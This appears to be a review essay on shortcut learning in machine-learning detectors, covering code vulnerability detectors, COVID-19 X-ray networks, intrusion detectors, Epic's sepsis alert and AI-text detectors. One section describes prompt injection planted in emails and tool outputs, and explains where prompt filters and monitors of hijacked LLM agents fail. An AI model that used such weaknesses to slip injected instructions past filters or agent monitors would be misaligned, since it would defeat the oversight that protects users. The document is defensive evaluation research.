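It is unsurprising that models can classify encrypted traffic without the payload, since they cannot read it. A good score without the content is more suspicious for source code, which is readable. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) examined detectors that receive a single function from a program and decide whether it has a security flaw. Of 81 papers on machine-learning vulnerability detection published in leading venues between 2020 and 2024, 88% defined the task this way.

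Risse and colleagues trained a standard boosted-tree model using only the number of times each word occurred in a function. This removed the order and structure of the code, which usually determine whether it is safe. For example, an overflow check only helps if it comes before the data is copied. The table compares F1 scores. The third column is calculated from the share of functions labeled "vulnerable", assuming the test set has the same share.

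| Dataset | Share labelled vulnerable | F1 from flagging everything | F1 from word counts | F1 of the leading detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BigVul | 4.5% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

Only the BigVul result is striking. On Devign, flagging every function would give a higher F1 than the word counts did, and nearly as high as the leading detector's. Accuracy is more informative there. Word counts reached 63% and the leading detector 68%, while calling every function safe would give 52%. On DiverseVul, the word counts were almost useless, though Risse and colleagues note that a different model or different features might still find shortcuts.

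Word counts also reflect content, because they include the names of risky operations, which a human reviewer would look for too. The same problem applies to Arp and colleagues' linear model, which used runs of three tokens and did as well as VulDeePecker.

Risse and colleagues had two security researchers review 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each dataset, to show that the functions lack the information needed to judge whether they are vulnerable. Only 39 in BigVul, 47 in Devign and 65 in DiverseVul had a real flaw. For all 151 of these, the reviewers needed to see code or settings outside the function to confirm the flaw. One function crashes if a caller passes it zero, but its code doesn't show whether any caller does. For 82 of 90 functions labelled safe, the team could invent a program in which the function would be vulnerable.

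A detector can do better than chance without being certain, so Risse and colleagues go too far when they conclude that spurious correlations are the only plausible explanation for the high scores. A function that divides by an unchecked number is more likely to be vulnerable than one that does not, even if nobody can be sure without seeing its callers. The wrong labels are a stronger reason to doubt the scores. If only 39% of the functions that BigVul labels vulnerable have a flaw, a detector that reproduced its labels perfectly would be wrong about most of the functions it flagged. An F1 of 0.96 therefore measures how well a detector predicts the labels, and is weak evidence that it can find flaws. Duplicate records, which an earlier audit found in such datasets, may also have raised the scores.

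### X-rays without lungs

Medical researchers can remove the content more cleanly by covering the organ that shows the disease. During the pandemic, many teams trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, blacked out the centre of each image, which removed most of the lungs, and trained networks on the rest. The results were similar to those with complete images, so the researchers concluded that the networks were learning patterns in the datasets unrelated to the disease.

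*Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening* repeated the experiment with several network designs. All of them remained highly accurate with the lungs removed from the images, so the problem was not limited to one design.

The effect of hiding the lungs depended on the dataset. *How intra-source imbalanced datasets impact the performance of deep learning* trained the same type of network on two collections. On Qata-COV19, the network's AUC stayed above 0.99 whether the images were complete, had the lungs cut out or had a box over the lungs. The box also hides the shape of the lungs, which a cut-out leaves visible and which might itself help a network. On BIMCV, performance dropped sharply when the lungs were hidden, so it is unlikely that the covering itself gave away the answer on Qata-COV19.

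*Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients* proposes a general test for dataset bias. If a dataset is unbiased, a network's AUC should fall to about 0.5 as the lungs are removed from the images, and it should stay constant when the background is added to images that show only the lungs. This standard may be too strict for some diagnoses, such as an enlarged heart, which is visible on a chest X-ray but lies outside the lungs.

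*Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* reports the reverse experiment, covering everything except the lungs. The performance of four networks on a biased collection called COVIDxB8 did not change. Precision for COVID-19 was still between 0.95 and 0.98, and recall between 0.80 and 0.87. The study attributes this to differences in contrast and noise across the whole image, including the lungs. Covering the background would remove a hospital's label from the corner of a scan, but differences in how its machine renders the image would still be visible in the lungs.

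Removing the background can also remove useful information. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) trained networks to recognise several conditions at once, using tight or looser masks to cover the area outside the lungs. Tight masks always lowered performance, and looser ones lowered it less. The study suggests that the tight masks removed evidence that matters for diagnosis. This is plausible, but they could equally have removed a shortcut, which would also lower scores on images from the same source as the training images.

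### Whether the full detector uses the available shortcut

Because the X-ray and word-count experiments used models retrained without the content, they show only that a shortcut was available in the data. A detector given the whole input might still have judged the content, like the second company's detector in the running example. Risse and colleagues acknowledge that they did not prove that the leading detectors use such shortcuts.

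Even if this objection is correct, the detectors' test scores don't show that they use the content. If a model gets an AUC of 0.99 on images with the lungs removed, a score of 0.99 on images that include the lungs is no evidence that a network has learned to recognise the disease. It might have, but anyone who proposes using it would need to show that in some other way.

There is also some reason to expect detectors to use the shortcuts available to them. Shah and colleagues found in experiments that networks relied on a simple feature even when a complex one was more accurate. Detectors are therefore likely to rely on a shortcut as simple as the brightness of an image. The argument is weaker for word counts, because combining the counts of hundreds of words is not obviously simpler than reading the code.

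Direct evidence of shortcut reliance has to come from testing the trained detector. Zhao and colleagues randomised three fields in ET-BERT's test packets, and its accuracy fell from 97.4% to 19.5%. *Mask of truth* (2024) applied different masks to medical images in training and testing, for five chest conditions and the eye disease glaucoma. This allows a network trained on complete images to be tested on images without the organ, and vice versa. If the network trained on complete images still recognises the disease, it did not need the organ, but if it fails, the cause may be either the missing organ or the black area, which it never saw in training.

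Records in which the content and the shortcut disagree avoid this ambiguity because nobody has to alter them. The company's log has 448 requests with an error code and harmless-looking text, and 158 with suspicious text and no error. The tree flags all 448 and none of the 158, while a detector that judged the text would do the opposite. This comparison requires enough such records, but a dataset contains fewer of them as the shortcut gets closer to perfect. When there are too few, researchers have to create them or collect data elsewhere.

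## Tests on data from other places and times

Researchers check for shortcuts by training a detector in one setting and testing it, without retraining, on data from another network, hospital or year. An accident of data collection rarely recurs elsewhere, so the new data often contains records in which the shortcut and the content indicate different labels. If the detector learned the shortcut, its performance will usually fall.

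However, a fall in performance does not prove that a detector used a shortcut. In the running example, the tree's recall fell from 90% to 30% on the live site because the attackers there knew which pages existed. Suppose they had also disguised their text, so that only 30% of attacks contained the suspicious pattern. The recall of a detector that judged only the text would then have fallen from 70% to 30%, even though it used no shortcut.

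### What else can cause a drop

Even a change in the share of attacks can look like a failure. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, tested a decision tree on two samples from the same industrial network. Its F1 was 0.53 on one and 0.13 on the other, yet in both it flagged about 98% of attacks and 99% of harmless flows. The difference was that attacks made up 37% of the first sample and 7% of the second. (The 37% and the 99% follow from the published accuracy, precision and recall.)

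Each alternative explanation has its own check:

| Possible cause of a drop | Check |
| --- | --- |
| The share of attacks differs | Compare recall and false-positive rates instead of precision or F1 |
| The attacks are of other kinds | Compute recall for each kind, or repeat the same attacks under new conditions |
| The labels follow other rules, or the new data is harder | Train and test a second detector within the new data |
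| The new data lacks some fields | Retrain and test on the old data with only the shared fields |
| The detector relies on a shortcut | Remove the suspected field and see whether performance recovers on the new data but holds steady on the old |

Jacobs and colleagues repeated the same attack, using the original tool to generate 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks, whereas most studies change many things at once.

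### Two networks, tested in both directions

In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, Atif and Ali (2026) compared boosted trees with RoBERTa, a language model that received each flow as a line of text. They used versions of UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 that the University of Queensland had rebuilt from the original recordings to have identical fields. They drew equal numbers of attacks and harmless flows from each dataset, which rules out the first cause in the table. Within either dataset, both models had an F1 of at least 0.97.

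| Trained on | Tested on | Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UNSW-NB15 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Boosted trees | 87.1% | 27.5% |
| UNSW-NB15 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | RoBERTa | 87.1% | 77.6% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | UNSW-NB15 | Boosted trees | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | UNSW-NB15 | RoBERTa | 3.2% | 2.3% |

The last two false-positive rates follow from the published recall and balanced accuracy. In the first direction the detectors mostly raised false alarms, and in the second they missed nearly all attacks. RoBERTa's F1 of 0.66 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 is slightly below the 0.67 that flagging every flow would have scored.

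Atif and Ali suggest that results differ between the two directions because the datasets contain different attacks. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 consists largely of floods and password guessing, while UNSW-NB15 has quieter attacks, such as single exploits and probes. A detector trained on floods may have learned that attacks involve a lot of traffic. That rule works for floods but would find nothing in UNSW-NB15. If this explanation is right, the detector's missing 96% of attacks is not evidence of a shortcut. Recall for each kind of attack would show whether it is right, but the study recorded only totals.

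The evidence for a shortcut is better in the other direction, because Atif and Ali also removed suspicious fields in stages, retraining the trees on UNSW-NB15 after each one. The first two false-positive rates below are calculated from the F1 scores and the share of missed attacks.

| Fields removed | F1 on UNSW-NB15 | Recall on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | False-positive rate there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
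| TTL | 0.997 | 3.4% | 38% |
| TTL and packet lengths | 0.997 | 1.5% | 4% |
| TTL, packet lengths, server's TCP flags and TCP window sizes | 0.997 | 87.1% | 27.5% |

With only the TTL removed, the trees flagged harmless flows about eleven times as often as attacks. A detector with no useful information would flag both at the same rate, so some of the remaining fields must have misled the trees on the new network. Removing the flag and window-size fields corrected this and barely reduced performance on the old network, as one would expect if they were a shortcut. The result also fits the view that window size identifies a machine, although the flag fields were removed at the same time and may have mattered more.

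Atif and Ali conclude that removing such fields does not steadily improve transfer, because F1 on the new network fell from 0.049 to 0.028 before rising to 0.812. The drop comes from the choice of measure, since the average of recall and the share of harmless flows correctly passed rises at every stage, from 33% to 49% to 80%. The 87% recall is probably optimistic because Atif and Ali chose the final set of fields by its results on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, so a third network would give a fairer test.

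### Detectors that do worse than guessing

A reversal also appears in Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*. Their random forest was 95.1% accurate on UNSW-NB15 and 99.8% accurate on TON_IoT, a dataset of traffic from connected devices. Trained on one and tested on the other, it was 38.1% and 39.5% accurate. The error rates, calculated from the published scores, differ greatly between models:

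| Model | UNSW-NB15 to TON_IoT: recall | False-positive rate | TON_IoT to UNSW-NB15: recall | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 38% | 62% | 53% | 84% |
| Logistic regression | 99.8% | 100% | 46% | 76% |
| Naive Bayes | 5% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

The forest flagged harmless traffic more often than attacks in both directions. Logistic regression flagged practically every record in TON_IoT, so its 77.8% accuracy there reflects the proportion of attacks in the test records (77.9%) rather than good transfer.

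These results give little evidence of what caused the drop. The tests within one dataset used all its fields, while the tests across datasets used only the seven that both share, such as duration and byte counts. Testing within each dataset on those seven fields alone would have shown how much of the drop came from leaving out the others. Hossain and colleagues also turned the names of protocols and services into numbers. If they did this separately for each dataset, the same number could have stood for different services.

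Hakim and colleagues trained four small models on one industrial dataset, Edge-IIoTset, using 16 yes-or-no fields for port category, protocol and TCP flags. On that dataset, the models had a recall of 95% and a precision of 99%. On a second network, Gotham, they caught between 46% and 61% of attacks and flagged between 34% and 57% of harmless traffic. On a third, WUSTL-IIoT-2021, they caught between 67% and 98% of attacks but flagged at least 98% of harmless traffic. Data from that network has no TCP flags, so the team entered zeros for those fields in every flow. That alone could have caused many of the false alarms, if the models had learned to treat flows without flags as suspicious.

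The team had sorted port numbers into four broad categories to keep the models from memorising them, but these categories still dominated the SHAP values. The decision tree's top field was "no destination port", which describes 40.5% of attack traffic in the training network but only 0.4% in Gotham and 0.1% in WUSTL-IIoT-2021. Hakim and colleagues think this dependence is large enough to explain the failure.

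Attacks without a destination port cannot explain most of the tree's misses in Gotham. The tree caught 95.1% of attacks in its home dataset, where 40.5% of attacks had no destination port. Even if it caught all of those, it must have caught (0.951 − 0.405) / 0.595 = 92% of the others. If nothing else had changed, its recall in Gotham would have been about 92%, but it was 57%. The main cause could be the other port categories or different kinds of attack.

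Changes over time raise the same difficulty. Atif and Ali summarise a study in which Bui, Boffa and colleagues split a single network's traffic by date, so that the later part contained new attacks. A language model's weighted accuracy fell from 98% to 79%, but this may show only that new attacks are harder to recognise.

### A change of protocol with everything else held fixed

*The Colossus with Feet of Clay* avoids most of these problems by changing only how the browser and server exchange key material at the start of an encrypted connection. Its classifiers use encrypted traffic to identify which of 195 websites someone is visiting. Many sites have recently moved to a hybrid key exchange meant to withstand quantum computers, and 50.3% of 2,060 popular sites in the study already used it. The switch increases the browser's share of the key material from 32 to 1,216 bytes and the server's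 from 32 to 1,120, but doesn't change the pages.

The researchers loaded every site 120 times with each method, using the same browser and location and alternating between the two so that changes in the sites would affect both. Accuracy was as follows:

| Classifier | Main input | Old to old | New to new | Old to new | New to old |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUMUL | Running total of packet sizes | 77.3% | 76.6% | 19.2% | 27.8% |
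| DF | Packet directions | 58.6% | 59.0% | 37.3% | 49.2% |
| Tik-Tok | Packet sizes, directions and timing | 56.8% | 57.4% | 38.7% | 42.6% |
| ET-BERT | Bytes of the first packets | 93.2% | 93.3% | 62.6% | 60.4% |
| YaTC | Bytes of the first packets | 100.0% | 99.9% | 35.8% | 97.1% |

The "new to new" column shows that the sites are no harder to tell apart, since classifiers trained on the new traffic do as well as before. The labels and the number of visits per site are also unchanged. The rules that failed were tied to the old form of the handshake, which has nothing to do with which site a person visits. CUMUL may have lost the most because extra bytes at the start of a connection raise every later value in its running total.

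These figures cannot be split into missed cases and false alarms, as an attack detector's can. There are 195 labels and no "none of these" option, so every error is a miss for one site and a false alarm for another.

The team also gave DF's network other inputs. Packet length was the strongest single signal, but its accuracy fell the most, from 79.4% on old traffic to 43.1% on new traffic. Accuracy fell by 21 points with direction and by 18 with timing. Adding both to length raised accuracy slightly on old traffic, to 79.8%, but lowered it on new traffic, to 39.0%.

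YaTC's results should be treated with caution. Its reported accuracy was 72.5% on a test set with 80% new traffic. That figure is impossible if the set was drawn from the two original test sets, as the study describes. YaTC classified only 35.8% of the new test visits correctly. Even if the mixed set included all of those correctly classified visits and YaTC made no errors on the old traffic, its accuracy could be at most 56%.

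### Chest X-rays from new hospitals

Medical researchers ran the classic tests of this kind. The pneumonia example from Geirhos and colleagues comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), who trained networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Their study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, reports an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

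About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH X-rays. A network trained to identify an X-ray's source was right more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking the pooled X-rays by source alone gave an AUC of 0.86 for pneumonia.

The drop at Indiana could still have come from differences in patients or labels, so the team varied the strength of the shortcut by resampling the training data to make pneumonia either equally common at both sources or ten times as common at one. The imbalance raised performance on held-out X-rays from the same sources, but not on X-rays from Indiana. This is much stronger evidence of shortcut reliance than the drop alone, because the test hospital was the same in each comparison.

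In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee tested COVID-19 detectors on X-rays from other hospitals. Many developers had taken images with COVID-19 from one collection and images without it from another. Networks trained this way had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images but below 0.8 on images from other hospitals. Using explanation maps and altered images, the researchers found that the networks responded to text markers at the edges of the X-rays and the position of the patient's shoulders, among other things.

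DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a detector can pass a test at a new hospital and still rely on a shortcut, because hospitals share habits. If staff at different hospitals all X-ray their sickest patients in bed, the patient's position will predict serious illness at all of them, and a detector that relies on position would fail only at a hospital where the habit differed.

The AUC covers all thresholds at once, so it does not show whether these networks missed more patients or raised more false alarms. If a network relies on a shortcut based on the hospital, the kind of error probably depends on which training hospital the new one resembles. If the new images look like those from the hospital with many cases, healthy patients will get high scores, and if they look like those from the other hospital, sick patients will get low scores.

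### Prompt filters on unfamiliar datasets

A prompt filter checks text for forbidden requests and prompt injection before a language model acts on it. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the model will read, such as an email. Many collections of such text contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a filter can label the text correctly just by recognising which collection it came from.

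Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested a filter on 105,000 prompts from 18 collections. The filter was a linear model that took as input the internal values of a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, as it processed each prompt. Its AUC was 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, in which every collection contributes to both training and testing, but 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole collection at a time. With three other language models, the gap was between 8 and 16.5 points.

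Some collections contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so each measures one kind of error. Mosscap is a set of attempts to extract a password. The filter missed 0.5% of these attacks when it had trained on other Mosscap prompts and 20.6% when it had not. On the Enron collection of office emails, the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when Enron was left out of training. Across all the held-out data, the filter flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts. It caught almost all attacks that involved an agent's tools but missed between 17% and 33% of attacks in every other category.

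A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's collection 96.6% of the time, so a detector could have used the collection as a shortcut. Whether this caused the gap is less clear. Fomin identified 14 internal features whose usefulness depended on particular collections, but removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that shortcuts are the cause. Other features may have carried the same information, as in the two-tree forest. Some held-out collections also contain attacks unlike any in the rest of the data, which could also explain the gap.

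Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 released filters between an AI agent and its tools, where many of them would be used. Such an agent calls tools like a calendar or a customer database, and an attacker may have written part of what a tool returns. Liu ran the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without attacks, so every output was known to be harmless. A second version of the outputs contained planted attacks. The third test set, BIPIA, has attacks in emails, tables and answers about code.

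| Filter | False positives at default threshold: AgentDojo | τ-bench | Attacks caught at 1% false positives: BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

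PIGuard was the best filter on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. Its public training data includes 1,116 BIPIA inputs, which explains the first result. The data also includes most of the attack sentences that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the τ-bench outputs with a sentence it had trained on and 55.8% of those with a new one. The comparison is rough because only nine sentences were new, but training on an attack sentence evidently helped little when the text around it had an unfamiliar form.

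### How format, source and wording produce false alarms

The harmless outputs that the filters flagged contain no instructions. PIGuard gave its highest possible score, 1.00, to a tool's message that a password had been updated. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but two thirds of the harmless outputs from τ-bench.

Liu showed that format was part of the reason by changing only the format. AgentDojo's tools return lists in which every value has a name. When Liu removed the names, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and the detector still caught about 74% of attacks. Removing links, badges and table markup from software projects' README files cut its false-positive rate from 24.6% to 5.6%.

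A filter called Sheltron also receives a label for the source of the text. It flagged 85.6% of the harmless τ-bench outputs when they were labeled "other", and 4.4% of the same outputs when they were correctly labeled as tool results. The designers meant the filter to use this label, so the dependence is not a fault. But a company that labeled its agent's tool results "other" would get about twenty times as many false alarms on such data.

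Wording is the best-studied cause. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced a test called NotInject, made entirely of harmless prompts. Its designers looked for words that are much more frequent in injection attacks than in ordinary prompts, discarded unsuitable ones, and had language models write harmless sentences around the rest. There are 113 sentences with one such word, 113 with two and 113 with three. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) ran current filters on them:

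| Filter | One word | Two words | Three words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granite | 1.8% | – | 10.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The counts are small (10.6% is 12 prompts), but the false alarm rate never falls as the number of these words rises. Sentences with three such words may also differ in topic from those with one. Replacing the words and keeping the rest of each sentence would separate the effect of the words from that of the topic.

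*PIDS-Bench* (2026) repeats a warning from NotInject's designers that the test may underestimate false alarms on realistic prompts from varied fields. PIGuard comes from research on reducing this kind of false alarm, and it still flagged the password message. *CAPTURE* (2025) therefore places the words in harmless requests within a particular setting, such as questions about films or share prices.

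The newest general models do better but still have the problem. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested how well leading models find injections in web pages. Opus 5.5 had the lowest false-positive rate among them but still rejected about 4% to 5% of harmless pages. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on all three text versions of the pages, while the order of the other strong models changed with how the page was presented.

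### Records of hijacked agents

Other detectors look for the effects of a successful injection in the record of an agent's tool calls. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained five of these detectors on AgentDrift, a set of artificial records, and tested them on real runs from AgentDojo. All five had an AUC between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than chance. When the same kinds of detector were trained and tested on AgentDojo, the AUC was between 0.74 and 0.996. Detectors could therefore learn from the AgentDojo data, and the original five failed because of what they had learned from AgentDrift.

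Hijacked runs tend to have shorter tool outputs in AgentDrift but slightly longer ones in AgentDojo. The detector that read the full text had an AUC of 0.999 on AgentDrift, where the word "2026" occurs in 74% of harmless records and 5% of hijacked ones. Within AgentDojo, a search for five fixed attack phrases identified hijacked runs almost perfectly. A high score within the new data therefore does not prove that a detector has learned what a hijacking looks like.

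A released monitor, AlignmentCheck, did transfer, with an AUC of 0.93 on AgentDojo. It uses a language model to check whether each action serves the user's request, and it was not trained on either dataset. But its developers had evaluated its instructions on AgentDojo, so this figure may be somewhat too high.

### Which changes caused which errors

The clearest cases can be set side by side:

| Detector and test | Main change | Attacks missed | Harmless cases flagged |
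| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 to UNSW-NB15 | From floods to quieter attacks | 96% | 3% |
| Text model, AgentDrift to AgentDojo | Wording of the records | 100% | 0% |
| Fomin's filter on Mosscap | Unfamiliar attacks | 21% | – |
| Fomin's filter on Enron | Unfamiliar harmless text | – | 17% |
| ProtectAI v2 on τ-bench | Format of harmless text | – | 67% |
| Granite on NotInject | Attack words in harmless text | – | 11% |

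Detectors miss attacks mostly when they rely on a feature specific to the attacks in their training data, such as high volume or a fixed phrase, that the new attacks lack. False alarms come mostly from relying on features that harmless data can also have, such as markup, an unusual format or a suspicious word. Both patterns fit the earlier rule for recall and the false-positive rate.

PIGuard on AgentDojo fits the rule especially well. Removing the field names cut its false alarms by two thirds and barely affected recall, which is how a detector behaves if either the format or the attack text is enough to trigger it. The rule also helps interpret the NotInject figures, which are false-positive rates among prompts that contain the words. The effect on a real service depends on what share of its harmless prompts contain them. If 2% of harmless prompts contained three such words, Granite's 10.6%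 would add only about 0.2 points to its overall false-positive rate.

The rule works less well when a whole network changes. It assumes that only the frequency of each kind of case changes and that the detector treats each kind as before. Abbasi and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption by hiding every tool name in AgentDrift's own test records. One detector's false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%, and another's from 4.5% to 74%. Neither detector's training data included an unknown tool, so nothing in that data determined how the detector would respond to one.

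## What has been observed in detectors in use

Researchers who have a detector's code or training data can retrain it without a suspicious field, but customers of a commercial product usually can't. A hospital that buys an alert, or a journal that screens manuscripts, receives a score or a label but seldom knows what was in the training data. It can compare the output with its own records of what turned out to be true, and it can sometimes alter an input to see whether the score changes. Public records of failures are also scarce. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* notes that US rules don't require a central report when a patient misses appropriate care because of faulty AI.

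### Epic's sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment lowers the risk of death. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis. It uses logistic regression, a linear method, to turn fields from a patient's record into a risk score from 0 to 100, which it updates every 15 to 20 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it before anyone outside the company had published a validation.

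The first large test came from the University of Michigan's hospital. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covered 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model had an AUC of 0.63, counting only scores from before the onset of sepsis. Epic had claimed at least 0.76 in its information sheet, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. At the hospital's alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, so about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

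Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag many patients, and that each hospital has to tune the model before use. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company also said that customers have "complete transparency" into the model. Epic's point about the threshold doesn't rebut the main finding, because the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold and a higher one would have missed even more patients.

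### How a doctor's order gives away the diagnosis

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis in a feverish, confused patient and orders a blood culture, a lactate test and perhaps antibiotics. The orders enter the electronic record, and antibiotics were one of the inputs to Epic's model. At the next update the patient's score rises, and an alert may go off. If the patient later meets the formal criteria for sepsis, the alert counts as a correct early warning, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis.

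The way Epic trained the model made this more likely. According to Healthcare Innovation, Karandeep Singh, one of the leaders of the 2021 study, told Michigan Medicine Laboratories that Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis and had set the onset at the time a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came from scores after that moment. They took 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis, discarded all scores after a chosen cut-off, and used the highest remaining score for each stay. They looked for orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests.

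| Scores counted | AUC | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any order for fluids | 0.61 | – | 8% |
| Also before any order for antibiotics or fluids | 0.55 | – | – |
| Also before any blood culture | 0.53 | – | 6% |
| Also before any blood culture or lactate test | 0.49 | – | – |
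| Also before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model does no better than picking patients at random, because its precision of 5% equals the share of all stays that involved sepsis. The cut-off matters in practice because in 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria.

Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage. It is a borderline case under the earlier definition because the model does have the orders in real use, but they arrive too late for the doctor to learn anything new from the alert.

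Part of the drop occurs because sepsis is harder to predict earlier, when the record contains less. To separate this effect from reliance on orders, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 before the criteria to 0.51 before any order, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47. The 0.06 difference is a rough estimate of how much reliance on orders contributed to the drop.

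Part of the shared drop may come from the scoring method. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of arrival, while the median stay of patients without sepsis was 86 hours. If the team counted scores over the whole stay for patients without sepsis, those patients had many more chances of a high score, which would lower the AUC for any model and could explain how it fell below 0.5. The same effect would have inflated the whole-stay AUC of 0.87, because patients with sepsis stayed about three times as long as the others.

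### Epic's reply and the second version

A spokesperson for Epic responded to the 2024 study by citing hospitals that had reported benefits, including 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, found that emergency patients got antibiotics faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see the alerts. These results are compatible with the Michigan findings, because an alert that repeats a doctor's suspicion could still speed up treatment, for example by bringing in a pharmacist or a second doctor.

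Epic released a second version in 2022. According to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic now recommends training the model on each hospital's own data, uses a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, and relies less on antibiotic orders. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the new version still receives records of medication and procedures.

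Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUC before the onset of sepsis was 0.82 to 0.92. Counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture lowered the range only slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90. This is good evidence that the second version depends much less on those orders than the first did. False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, precision was 13% to 26%.

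The study's definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient with sepsis whom no clinician treated counts as healthy. Scores based on these labels therefore can't measure whether the model finds patients whom clinicians missed. The alerts were also live, so they may have prompted some of the orders that later confirmed them. Wong, Currey and colleagues consider a large effect unlikely, because all four systems had already used the old version and the rate of sepsis did not change after the new one arrived.

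As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Predictable wording and non-native writers

A detector of AI-written text receives only the text, so any shortcut has to be a property of the wording. Many early tools used predictability. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and for a text of N words the average surprise is

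H = −(1/N) Σ log P(word | preceding words)

Perplexity, the usual measure, is e^H. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their own writing has a low perplexity, and the early tools flagged such text. (The models actually work with tokens, which can be parts of words.)

People who write in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary, which also makes their text predictable. In 2023 Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by Chinese students and 88 by American eighth-graders. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) reports that the average false-positive rate in that study was 61.3% for the Chinese students and 5.1% for the Americans. A fifth of the Chinese students' essays were flagged by all seven detectors. When Al Ali and colleagues measured both sets with a newer language model, H was 2.50 for the Chinese students and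 2.99 for the Americans (perplexities of about 12 and 20).

The two groups also differed in age and in what they wrote about. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) avoided this in *Style as a Confound* by comparing manuscripts by non-native authors with the same manuscripts after a native speaker had edited them. (One of the three works for the editing company that supplied the texts.) On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, four tools based purely on predictability flagged at least 99.8% of the originals and practically all the edited versions. Fast-DetectGPT, which also uses a language model's probabilities, flagged 25.2% of the originals and 31.6% of the edited versions. More polished English did not help, so non-native phrasing can't be the whole problem for these tools.

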